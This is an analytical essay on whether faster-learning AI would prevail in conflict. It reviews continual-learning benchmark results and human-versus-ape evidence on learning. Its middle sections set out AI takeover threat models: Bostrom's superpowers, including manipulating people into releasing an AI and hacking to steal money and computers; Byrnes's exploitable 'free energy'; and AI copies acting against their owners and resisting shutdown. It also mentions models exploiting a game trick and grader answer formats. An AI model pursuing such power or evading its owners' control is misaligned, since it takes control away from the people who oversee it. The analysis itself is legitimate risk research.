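Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played mostly with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The research group Epoch AI chose it for the test described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* because few models are likely to have memorised it and because mastering it can take dozens of attempts. In the test, a model plays the opening segment ten times, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts. Each attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model has the rulebook from the start, but it may not remember what happened unless it keeps notes.

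Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, for up to 60 hours each, and 13 finished. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. Early models scored far below an expert and did not improve with practice. On average, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than the median person, and it occasionally matches the best.

Astra's first results relied on a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, such as managing fatigue. The best human player had used the same trick, and no earlier model had discovered its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card to test learning across the whole game. In a real contest, though, finding such a trick could be enough to win.

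A model that plays well from its first attempt can get a high score without improving with practice. To isolate the effect of practice, Epoch AI compared models that had ten attempts with models that had only two and knew that both would count. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models were achieving two or three more. Newer models gain more partly because they take better notes. An outside audit in July had found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

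Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 attempts at the same segment, but stopped because the extra attempts made little difference. People may well level off too.

### Research and office work

Three later studies use tasks closer to paid work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues asked whether agents doing machine-learning research benefit from earlier projects. Each agent worked through streams of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes per problem. One version kept its files and conversation from one problem to the next, while the other started afresh every time.

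Memory made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the agents without memory had narrowed the gap to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions when it had memory, scoring 7.6 points higher. Opus 5, a stronger model, scored 0.9 points lower with memory than without. Memory therefore helped most when time was short, as it often is in a conflict.

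The researchers also gave fresh agents cards summarizing lessons from earlier experiments. Some received cards from related problems and others from unrelated ones. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card improved the final results by similar amounts. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from general advice about how to run experiments.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on 120 tasks written by more than 50 experts and covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, an engineer maintaining a computer chip first reviews which software fixes affect it and, in the fifth assignment, writes a notice to customers about its faults. The best system, Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of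 tasks. Allowing one revision after feedback raised the typical system's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points.

Those pass rates reflect both learning and existing skill. A system that fails the first assignment is also marked as failing the four it never sees, though it may simply be unable to do the work. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with and without experience, so its results are easier to interpret. It arranges 500 tasks into five sequences, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write instructions for itself to use later.

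Experience helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The largest improvement was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex's average score rose from 0.38 to 0.61. Its score on short-answer healthcare questions rose from 0.32 to 0.86, and a jump that large may partly reflect learning what form of answer the graders wanted. In the three subjects where the researchers checked, written instructions worked no better on average than keeping the earlier tasks and feedback in the context. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more instructions than the others but reused them less often.

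### How much data people and machines need

Language models take these tests after training on far more text than any person could read. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. An adult who heard and read a total of 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to take in that many. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, estimated that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. By that estimate, a 12-year-old has heard at most 84 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number in Llama 3's training text.

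The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. A child also learns from seeing, touching and talking with people, and inherits a brain that evolution has shaped. The model also learns more than a 12-year-old does, including how to write legal briefs in thirty languages. Even so, people clearly need much less language than models do to become fluent.

Neural networks don't always need huge amounts of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small one from scratch on about a thousand of ARC Prize's original puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the test puzzles, more than many large language models, though Vakde notes that people find the puzzles very easy.

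A modern model therefore learns very inefficiently during pretraining but can learn very efficiently afterwards. Developers pretrain a model once, and every later task benefits. In a contest, the relevant measure is how much new experience the model needs after pretraining, provided its training covered something similar. Otherwise, it may need far more experience than a person would.

### Are fixed weights a basic limit?

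On an optimistic reading, frontier models already learn new rules in fewer actions than people. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, said the model had in effect reached human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3, and called it a significant advance in how efficiently models learn to handle new environments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was also impressed but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and the best results where answers are easy to check.

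Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more basic criticism. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people write, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. Once in use, they do not learn this way. He thinks no amount of earlier training can make up for this, because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, including who it will work with and what those people want. He expects systems that learn continually, with no separate training phase, to replace today's models.

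The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the idea that a model with fixed weights cannot learn from its own actions. Astra tries something, sees what happens and revises its account of the rules. A weaker version of Sutton's criticism is more plausible. Experience that stays outside the weights has to fit into a context or a set of notes, and the model must find the right part when needed. As this version would predict, agents have trouble with older observations in Continual Learning Bench and benefit only a little from extra attempts at Earthborne Rangers.

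But the same results could just mean that models are bad at taking and using notes, a skill that improved between July and October. Running the same long sequences with and without weight updates would help settle the question. Asawa and colleagues tested no system that changes its weights, and the *Continual Learning Exam* used fixed weights throughout. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two approaches and found only a small benefit from weight updates, but their streams of tasks were short and gave unusually clear feedback.

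Letting the weights change also causes problems. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn. Their accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler model. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units prevented this, but the networks were much smaller than today's language models.

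Weights also stay fixed only until the next release, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. In a conflict, fixed weights would be the biggest disadvantage if an opponent changed its methods faster than the company could release new models.

### Months on a job

A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year. The longest streams in Qin and colleagues' study take two and a half hours, and ten attempts at Earthborne Rangers take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. *Continual Learning Exam* has 600 assignments, but an agent completes at most five before starting a new role. Asawa and colleagues say their sequences are shorter than many real deployments because longer ones would cost more and be harder to check.

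These tests differ from real work in more than length. Their designers make sure that earlier tasks are relevant to later ones, and feedback usually arrives at once. A new employee may wait months to discover that a decision was a mistake, and may never learn which part of it was wrong. They must also decide what is worth remembering before they know what they will need. An intelligence analyst who studies one foreign army for a year faces all of these problems, and also an opponent who is trying to mislead them.

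Most of the tests also lack a human score for comparison. ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers have one, and the best models do well on both. Snorkel AI is still collecting human results for some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench, so nobody yet knows whether an ordinary person would gain more or less than 0.24.

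## Why might the better learner be expected to win?

People who expect the better learner to win argue that learning is the skill that produces other skills, that software can learn in ways people cannot, and that a system that learns well enough can make itself a better learner.

Some versions of the case require the AI to have an advantage in level, meaning that it is more skilled than its rivals when the contest begins, while others require an advantage in rate, meaning that it gains skill faster. Suppose the defenders of a computer network have 20,000 hours of experience, and an attacker with none learns as much in one hour as the defenders do in ten. If both sides study around the clock, the attacker catches up after about 2,200 hours, or three months, so the contest favours the attacker only if it lasts longer than that.

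### Learning as the source of other skills

In *General intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses the term to mean an ability to learn a great variety of subjects that evolution did not build in. He contrasts people with bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, but they can look at both structures and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it.

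Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In one part of the supplement, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they point out that people now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, in machines of their own design. They judge how general a mind is by how much it can learn, not how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can also drive somewhere new or avoid rush-hour traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

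A broad learner can also look for ways to win that its opponent does not consider part of the contest. The Go program AlphaGo could only choose among legal moves. Yudkowsky imagines a more general AI with the same goal, which might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when they are tired, and that a phone call at night would wake him. It could then weaken his play by calling him at night, but only if it understood Go, people, sleep and telephones.

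Bostrom picks out six skills that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control of the world, and calls them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, from the reading group that Grace led on his book, lists them:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and persuading people to release it from their control.
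- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: creating weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the rest.

Bostrom thinks a system strong in one of these skills could acquire the others. An excellent AI researcher could build itself better social skills, and an excellent hacker could steal enough money to hire experts. According to *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, he distinguishes a system's direct reach (what it can do now) from its indirect reach (what it could do after developing new abilities). Systems with different strengths would differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach.

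However, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so his claim assumes an enormous advantage in level of skill from the start. A system that could out-hack all the world's security agencies combined could probably get whatever else it needed. A system that was merely better than any single hacker might lose its stolen computers before it had learned to do much with them, so it would also need an advantage in rate of learning.

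How quickly one skill leads to another depends on how much the two have in common. Yudkowsky notes that anyone who can drive a blue car can already drive a red one, whereas programs became superhuman at Go without learning to do most other things. He suspects that people underestimate the overlap between skills. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between sailing a ship and working a forge, because he did not know that both rely on the same parts of the brain to correct movements. James Fodor objects, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, that many human abilities are unrelated and some even interfere with each other. A reader's comment on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that both could be right, because the general part of intelligence may be only a capacity to build specialised skills, which could themselves be quite separate.

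None of this implies that the learning is fast. *General intelligence* treats rapid gains in ability as a separate question, though it notes that people who believe in general intelligence tend to expect them.

### Speed, copying and pooled experience

Bostrom estimates that electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. Each step of a model's reasoning takes a vast number of operations, so a model does not think ten million times faster than a person. But it can read a long book in less time than a person takes to read a page.

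Copying may matter more than speed. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, each with all the model's skills. But copies can't fully replace speed. Grace notes that someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. A hundred copies can run a hundred separate experiments at once, but they can't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

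Unlike people, AI systems might also be able to merge what they have learned. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that this ability alone might be enough to produce superintelligence. He began by noting that the models of the time did not improve on the job as employees do. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

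Patel then imagined that developers had solved the problem. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, each learning its own job, and the model would combine what they learned, in effect learning every job in the world at once. Patel thought such a model might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without any further improvement in its algorithms. A million copies working full-time hours would gain a million years of work experience every year. If a doctor sees a rare illness once in 20 years, 100,000 copies doing the same work would see 5,000 cases a year.

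Cursor already does this on a small scale by retraining its coding model on the reactions of all its users, so a correction from one can improve the model for everyone. Pooling lessons from every kind of job would be harder, because a rule that works in one setting can cause harm in another, and many customers would not want a supplier to learn from their secrets.

Pooling what copies learn helps most when the same situation comes up in many places. Millions of hours in accounting offices would teach a model little about a particular enemy's air defences, though they might teach it more about persuasion. Copies that tested software for weaknesses every day would learn a lot about hacking.

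Patel argued that a faster learner would become the more capable one as experience accumulated. He didn't expect this to surprise the world. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and he expected companies to release flawed early versions first. The note-taking agents that now get better with practice at the card game Earthborne Rangers look like such versions. Patel has since expressed doubt that the gains would grow out of control.

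### Learning applied to the learner

A system that can learn any skill can learn AI research, and it can then use that skill to improve itself. Bostrom describes the result with a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort increases as it becomes more intelligent.

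How fast the system then improves depends on recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it rises with the square of intelligence, each doubling takes four times as long. The system improves itself in all three cases, but the improvement accelerates only in the first.

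The formula does not show which case is realistic. A 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that technology has long helped people improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop does not show that the loop is fast.

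This step depends on rate more than any other step does, because the rate of learning itself has to rise, and rise faster than it does for rivals who are using AI to improve their own systems.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, thinks a sudden jump could happen even without self-improvement. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast leap in AI ability.)

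Most AI researchers expect that using AI in a new field will take a development project, even if AI systems eventually carry it out. Byrnes thinks no project will be necessary, because a copy of the new system will learn the job as a person would. He gives the example of running a restaurant. A developer of language models might collect files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for the model to practise in, but human restaurant owners have never needed either. This difference matters when the necessary data doesn't exist, as it may not for a new weapon or an unfamiliar enemy, although one reader thought it unimportant because the AI ends up able to do the job either way.

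His argument that the new algorithm could arrive suddenly goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet found. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is largely one learning algorithm repeated many times, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome.
2. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. The new system would have to work out almost everything for itself, so it would look unimpressive until it was close to human level.
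3. By then the hard problems would be solved. Byrnes compares the system to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, he says, but going far beyond it took little more.
4. Nothing else would slow the system down much. Byrnes guesses that training one to human level would take no more computing power than a single gaming graphics card can supply.

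Byrnes estimates that getting the new algorithm from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The forecast AI 2027, which assumes that language models will reach superintelligence, puts the research at millions of person-years. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new algorithm was 5 to 25 years away.

The resulting system would still have gaps in its knowledge. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all in constant communication. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first. But after a day of reading and experimenting, which for them would be months or years, they would understand it better than any human expert. Their advantage in learning speed would become an advantage in knowledge within days.

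Byrnes thinks such a system would almost inevitably have a decisive strategic advantage. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly protected computers, overlooked ways to make money and people who are easy to manipulate. He argues that weaker AI systems could not use up these opportunities beforehand because they would not be clever enough to find them all, so a much more capable system would find some that nobody else could see. The first AI to steal some computer chips would also be better able to steal more.

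The main objection is that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. In a reply to Byrnes, one reader argues that developers would combine this version with language models and imitation, so it would be useful well before it was superhuman. The reader notes that the central ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to make them work this well. Programs also took many years to progress from amateur to champion at chess and Go. The reader estimates that even for AlphaZero, going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

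How long such an increase would take depends on how efficient the first working version is. According to Patel, the computing power used to train leading systems grows more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, a 30-fold to 300-fold increase takes two and a half to four years. Everyone would have that long to prepare if the first version already filled the world's largest data centres, but if it ran on one graphics card, its developer could rent 300 more the same afternoon. The argument therefore depends heavily on Byrnes's guess about computing power, which is based on his own views of how the brain works.

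Other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple, or hoped that AI systems would learn badly before they learned well, which would give people some warning.

Byrnes also underestimated language models. He wrote that imitation naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. But GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which it could hardly have copied from human writing. If language models keep improving, a new kind of learner will face defenders who already have very capable AI, and it will have fewer easy opportunities.

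### Is there room above human skill?

A better learner benefits from extra learning only when a task has room for improvement, which Grace calls headroom. Even the cleverest player can't beat a competent one at noughts and crosses. She suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they could be, so no designer could make one twice as good. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. The weather, for example, is chaotic, so AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can.

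Grace expects plenty of headroom in other tasks, including those where thinking time is the bottleneck and those where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic. She expects the same in competitive tasks, where a skill's value depends on being better than the opponent. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but doesn't think this is obvious.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that brains are already reasonably efficient, which would leave less room to improve on them. One reader replied that the same argument would seem to rule out the gap between humans and other animals. Byrnes lists ways to improve on the brain without making each neuron more efficient, such as adding neurons, running faster, being more curious, and merging what several copies have learned.

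Conflict is one of the competitive tasks, so the objection is weaker there than it first appears. A commander does not need to be twice as good as the enemy's to win, and one of Grace's readers argued that slightly better military tactics could defeat a nation. However, some parts of a conflict have hard limits. No amount of learning makes a missile carry more energy than its fuel contains, or lets a spy predict an event that depends on chance. Headroom limits how large an advantage in ability can become, but a faster learner could still reach the limit first.

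### Intelligence is only one input

Grace's other objection is that power also comes from money, allies, social standing and trust. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She also notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

A reader replied that studies of IQ and income rarely cover IQs above 130, and that the very highest levels of intelligence might matter most. Grace anticipates another possible reply, that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. She points to chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Her evidence is good evidence against the idea that a modest advantage in intelligence overwhelms everything else, but it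 is less relevant to a learner that keeps its knowledge for centuries and can copy itself, because no person has ever been able to do either.

Grace also asks why a more intelligent actor should be expected to overtake one that starts with more power. It would have to gain power faster, and the other side can often interfere with that. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried that an AI could trade so well that it acquired much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or allow trading only in person and on paper, before they let that happen. The AI could lose despite trading better than anyone else, because its opponents would control the rules. This objection is strongest against an AI acting for itself, which might have neither legal rights nor anyone's trust.

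The humans in these comparisons also have tools. Grace points out that an AI able to make art by itself would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with AI tools in late 2022. She thinks people with good tools could keep up in large, one-off tasks such as advanced science, but she expects independent AI systems to have a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change quickly. This advantage would matter more in a cyberattack that lasts minutes than in a weapons programme that lasts years.

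### Large numbers of ordinary learners

The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. Grace points out that it took this long even with von Neumann working on it. She argues that anyone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to match such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Copying could supply that factor. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued this in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He thought that if the copies worked together against humanity, they could threaten civilisation even if none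 of them was cleverer than a capable person.

Karnofsky's argument requires AI systems to have an advantage in their combined level of ability, which comes from the number of copies. The copies would still have to learn new things, but they would not need to learn faster than people do. If Karnofsky is right, refuting the claims about superior learning would not remove the danger. Grace agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters. She writes that AI systems with a combined ability only slightly greater than von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She adds that much of the systems' labour might go into work their owners assign.

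More minds do not always produce proportionally more results. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb everything it produces. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, a physicist who worked on graphene, said that the first experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. Copies of an AI that pooled their knowledge would have less trouble keeping up with each other's work, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

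The size of such a workforce also depends on who has the chips. A rival with as many chips and an equally efficient model could run as many copies. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would be using their computers, and would have to stop the owners from switching the copies off.

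## Does human dominance over other animals show that learning ability wins?

People who expect the better learner to win often point to our own species. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago. There are now about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what humans do with forests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the comparison with AI the gorilla problem, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects several versions of the comparison.

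The reasoning has four steps:

1. People and chimpanzees differ only modestly in body and brain.
2. People nevertheless control what happens to chimpanzees.
3. They do so because they have greater general intelligence.
4. An AI system that exceeded people by as much would therefore control what happens to people.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the second species argument in *AGI Safety From First Principles* (2020). In his version, people control the world because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems became better at those tasks and did not want to obey, humanity might be only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo adds that the systems would also have to pursue large, long-term goals of their own that conflict with what people want. The comparison with chimpanzees may show how superior intelligence can affect those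 who lack it, but it is not evidence about whether AI systems will have such goals.

The third step matters most for the argument about learning. If people prevail over other animals because each person learns better than a chimpanzee, an AI that learns better still might prevail over people. But if something else explains human dominance, an AI would need that as well as superior learning ability.

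### Individual intelligence or shared knowledge

Intelligence does not generally decide which animals dominate. Grace points out that elephants are much smarter than gnats but do not rule them or have obviously more control over their surroundings. One answer is that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, which elephants have not reached. That is plausible, but only one living species has crossed the threshold, so it is hard to tell what else crossing it required.

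Human history suggests that dominance over other animals required much more than learning ability. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people foraged in small bands. Their brains were already about as large as ours 100,000 years ago, but there was little sign then that they would one day decide the fate of every other ape. Human knowledge and population have grown enormously since.

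Grace concludes that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the American's power comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived in between. Without their discoveries, she writes, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She also credits better coordination, since the American has banks and instant messaging while the genius has only an occasional meeting of several tribes.

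Shared knowledge cannot fully explain human dominance, however. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, and the animals learned some signs and tricks but never learned to read or farm. Since knowledge helps only animals that can absorb it, humans may dominate because they are better learners, mainly through cultural learning, in which people acquire knowledge from others and skills accumulate over generations.

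### Children, apes and a puzzle box

Two well-known experiments compared the abilities of humans and apes. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two hypotheses. The first was that people have more general intelligence, in which case young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. The second was that people have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, in which case young children should do better only on social tasks, because they have not yet absorbed much of what their society knows.

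The researchers tested 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, following a person's gaze, and working out what a person was trying to do.

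On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees beat the children at three of these tasks, including using the stick. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the two ape species only 33% to 36%.

This pattern fits the cultural hypothesis much better than the idea that people are ahead at everything. But the children were toddlers, and they already matched chimpanzees who were on average four times as old. They might pull ahead on physical problems later simply because their brains keep growing. The testers were also all human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. Most of the tasks measured what the participants could already do rather than how fast they learned.

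Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, looked more directly at how skills build up in a group. They gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Testing them in groups meant that anyone who solved a stage could pass the solution on. Sliding a door released a piece of carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple, and turning a dial released grapes. The children instead received stickers that got larger and more attractive at each stage.

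Fifteen of the 35 children reached the final stage, compared with one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins. When the researchers trained a chimpanzee to solve the whole box and put her back in her group, the others did not do much better. The children taught one another 23 times, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The researchers saw no teaching or gifts of food among the chimpanzees or capuchins. Eleven children neither copied others nor received instruction or gifts, and none of them reached the final stage.

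Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, copying and generosity explain why human knowledge accumulates. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) later reported that nine of 35 children solved the same box when working alone.

| Who tried the box | Time with the box | Number | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
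| Capuchins, in a group | 53 hours | About 20 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees, in groups | 30 hours per group | 33 | 1 |
| Children, in groups | 2.5 hours per group | 35 | 15 |
| Children, alone | Up to 20 minutes each | 35 | 9 |

The difference between 15 and nine could be due to chance. Being in a group seems to have helped mainly with getting started, since 19 children working alone failed to solve even the first stage, compared with eight in groups.

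The children who worked alone did far better than the chimpanzees in about a ninetieth of the time, so teaching and copying during the experiment cannot explain the whole difference between the species. The children may have been better at solving the puzzle. Their culture may also have prepared them for it, since they had grown up with buttons, dials and toys.

Reindl and colleagues note that researchers disagree about when culture counts as cumulative. Some require only that a skill improve as animals or people pass it on. Japanese macaques, whose methods of washing food became more efficient over 60 years, may meet that standard. Others require the result to be something no individual could have invented alone, such as a bow and arrow. The puzzle box meets only the weaker standard, because some children solved it by themselves. Human power over other species depends on knowledge that meets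 the stronger standard. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, said the experiment shows that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in chimpanzees, not that they have none.

### Explorers, islanders and Neanderthals

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe more of their power to accumulated culture than to individual brainpower. Some of his best evidence comes from European explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably.

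In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two well-equipped ships to look for a route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. After almost three years in the Arctic, the 105 surviving men abandoned them and set out on foot, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for generations, knew how to find seals' breathing holes in the ice, build houses from snow and sew warm clothing from caribou skin. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik, and his crew did well.

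Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began to gather and prepare it themselves. They ate plenty of it but grew weaker and died. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably skipped steps in the traditional preparation that make it safe. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

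These cases don't isolate the effect of intelligence. Franklin's men were sick and exhausted, and there may have been too many of them to live by hunting in one place. They also had little time to experiment, while the Netsilik had inherited the results of centuries of trial and error. But their lack of time supports Henrich's point, since an intelligent person who needs to eat this week cannot repeat centuries of experiments.

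Henrich's most disputed example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 and had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but they no longer did either. In a 2004 paper, Henrich suggested that the population had become too small to preserve difficult skills. He assumed that everyone in a society tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass their model through luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these exceptions. The result is a formula:

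Change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 9 and β is 1, a population of 4,000 learners loses about 0.13 units of skill per generation, while one of 400,000 gains about 4.5. A population needs about 4,500 learners to avoid losing skill.

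The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that data on other hunter-gatherers do not show the link between population and technology that the model predicts, and that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for their needs. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and other fatty foods were more worth the effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues also rejected the broader theory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that, among ten island societies in the Pacific, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. This dispute is about whether population size explains why a society gains or loses technology. Henrich's more basic claim, that people rely heavily on inherited knowledge, does not depend on the Tasmanian case.

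Population size may also have mattered to the Neanderthals. In a talk quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom asks why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals switched humanity off, and answers that people can anticipate threats and plan around them. Neanderthals would be a closer analogy than chimpanzees, because their brains were about as large as ours and they made sophisticated tools. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory, but nobody knows how much superior thinking or learning contributed to this. Climate, disease and interbreeding may all have played a part, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. A 2019 study by Vaesen and other colleagues found that inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates and bad luck could have been enough to wipe out such small populations, even if modern humans had no advantage.

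### What the cultural explanation implies for AI

Grace infers that one clever system would not inherit humanity's advantage. Someone twice as clever as anyone else today can buy a larger share of the technology everyone uses, but does not get technology that is twice as good. She therefore doubts that an AI slightly cleverer than a person could match the Manhattan Project. An AI's power would also depend on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold office. If its owners kept everything it earned, its work would increase their power rather than its own. A company or government using an obedient AI would not face this limit.

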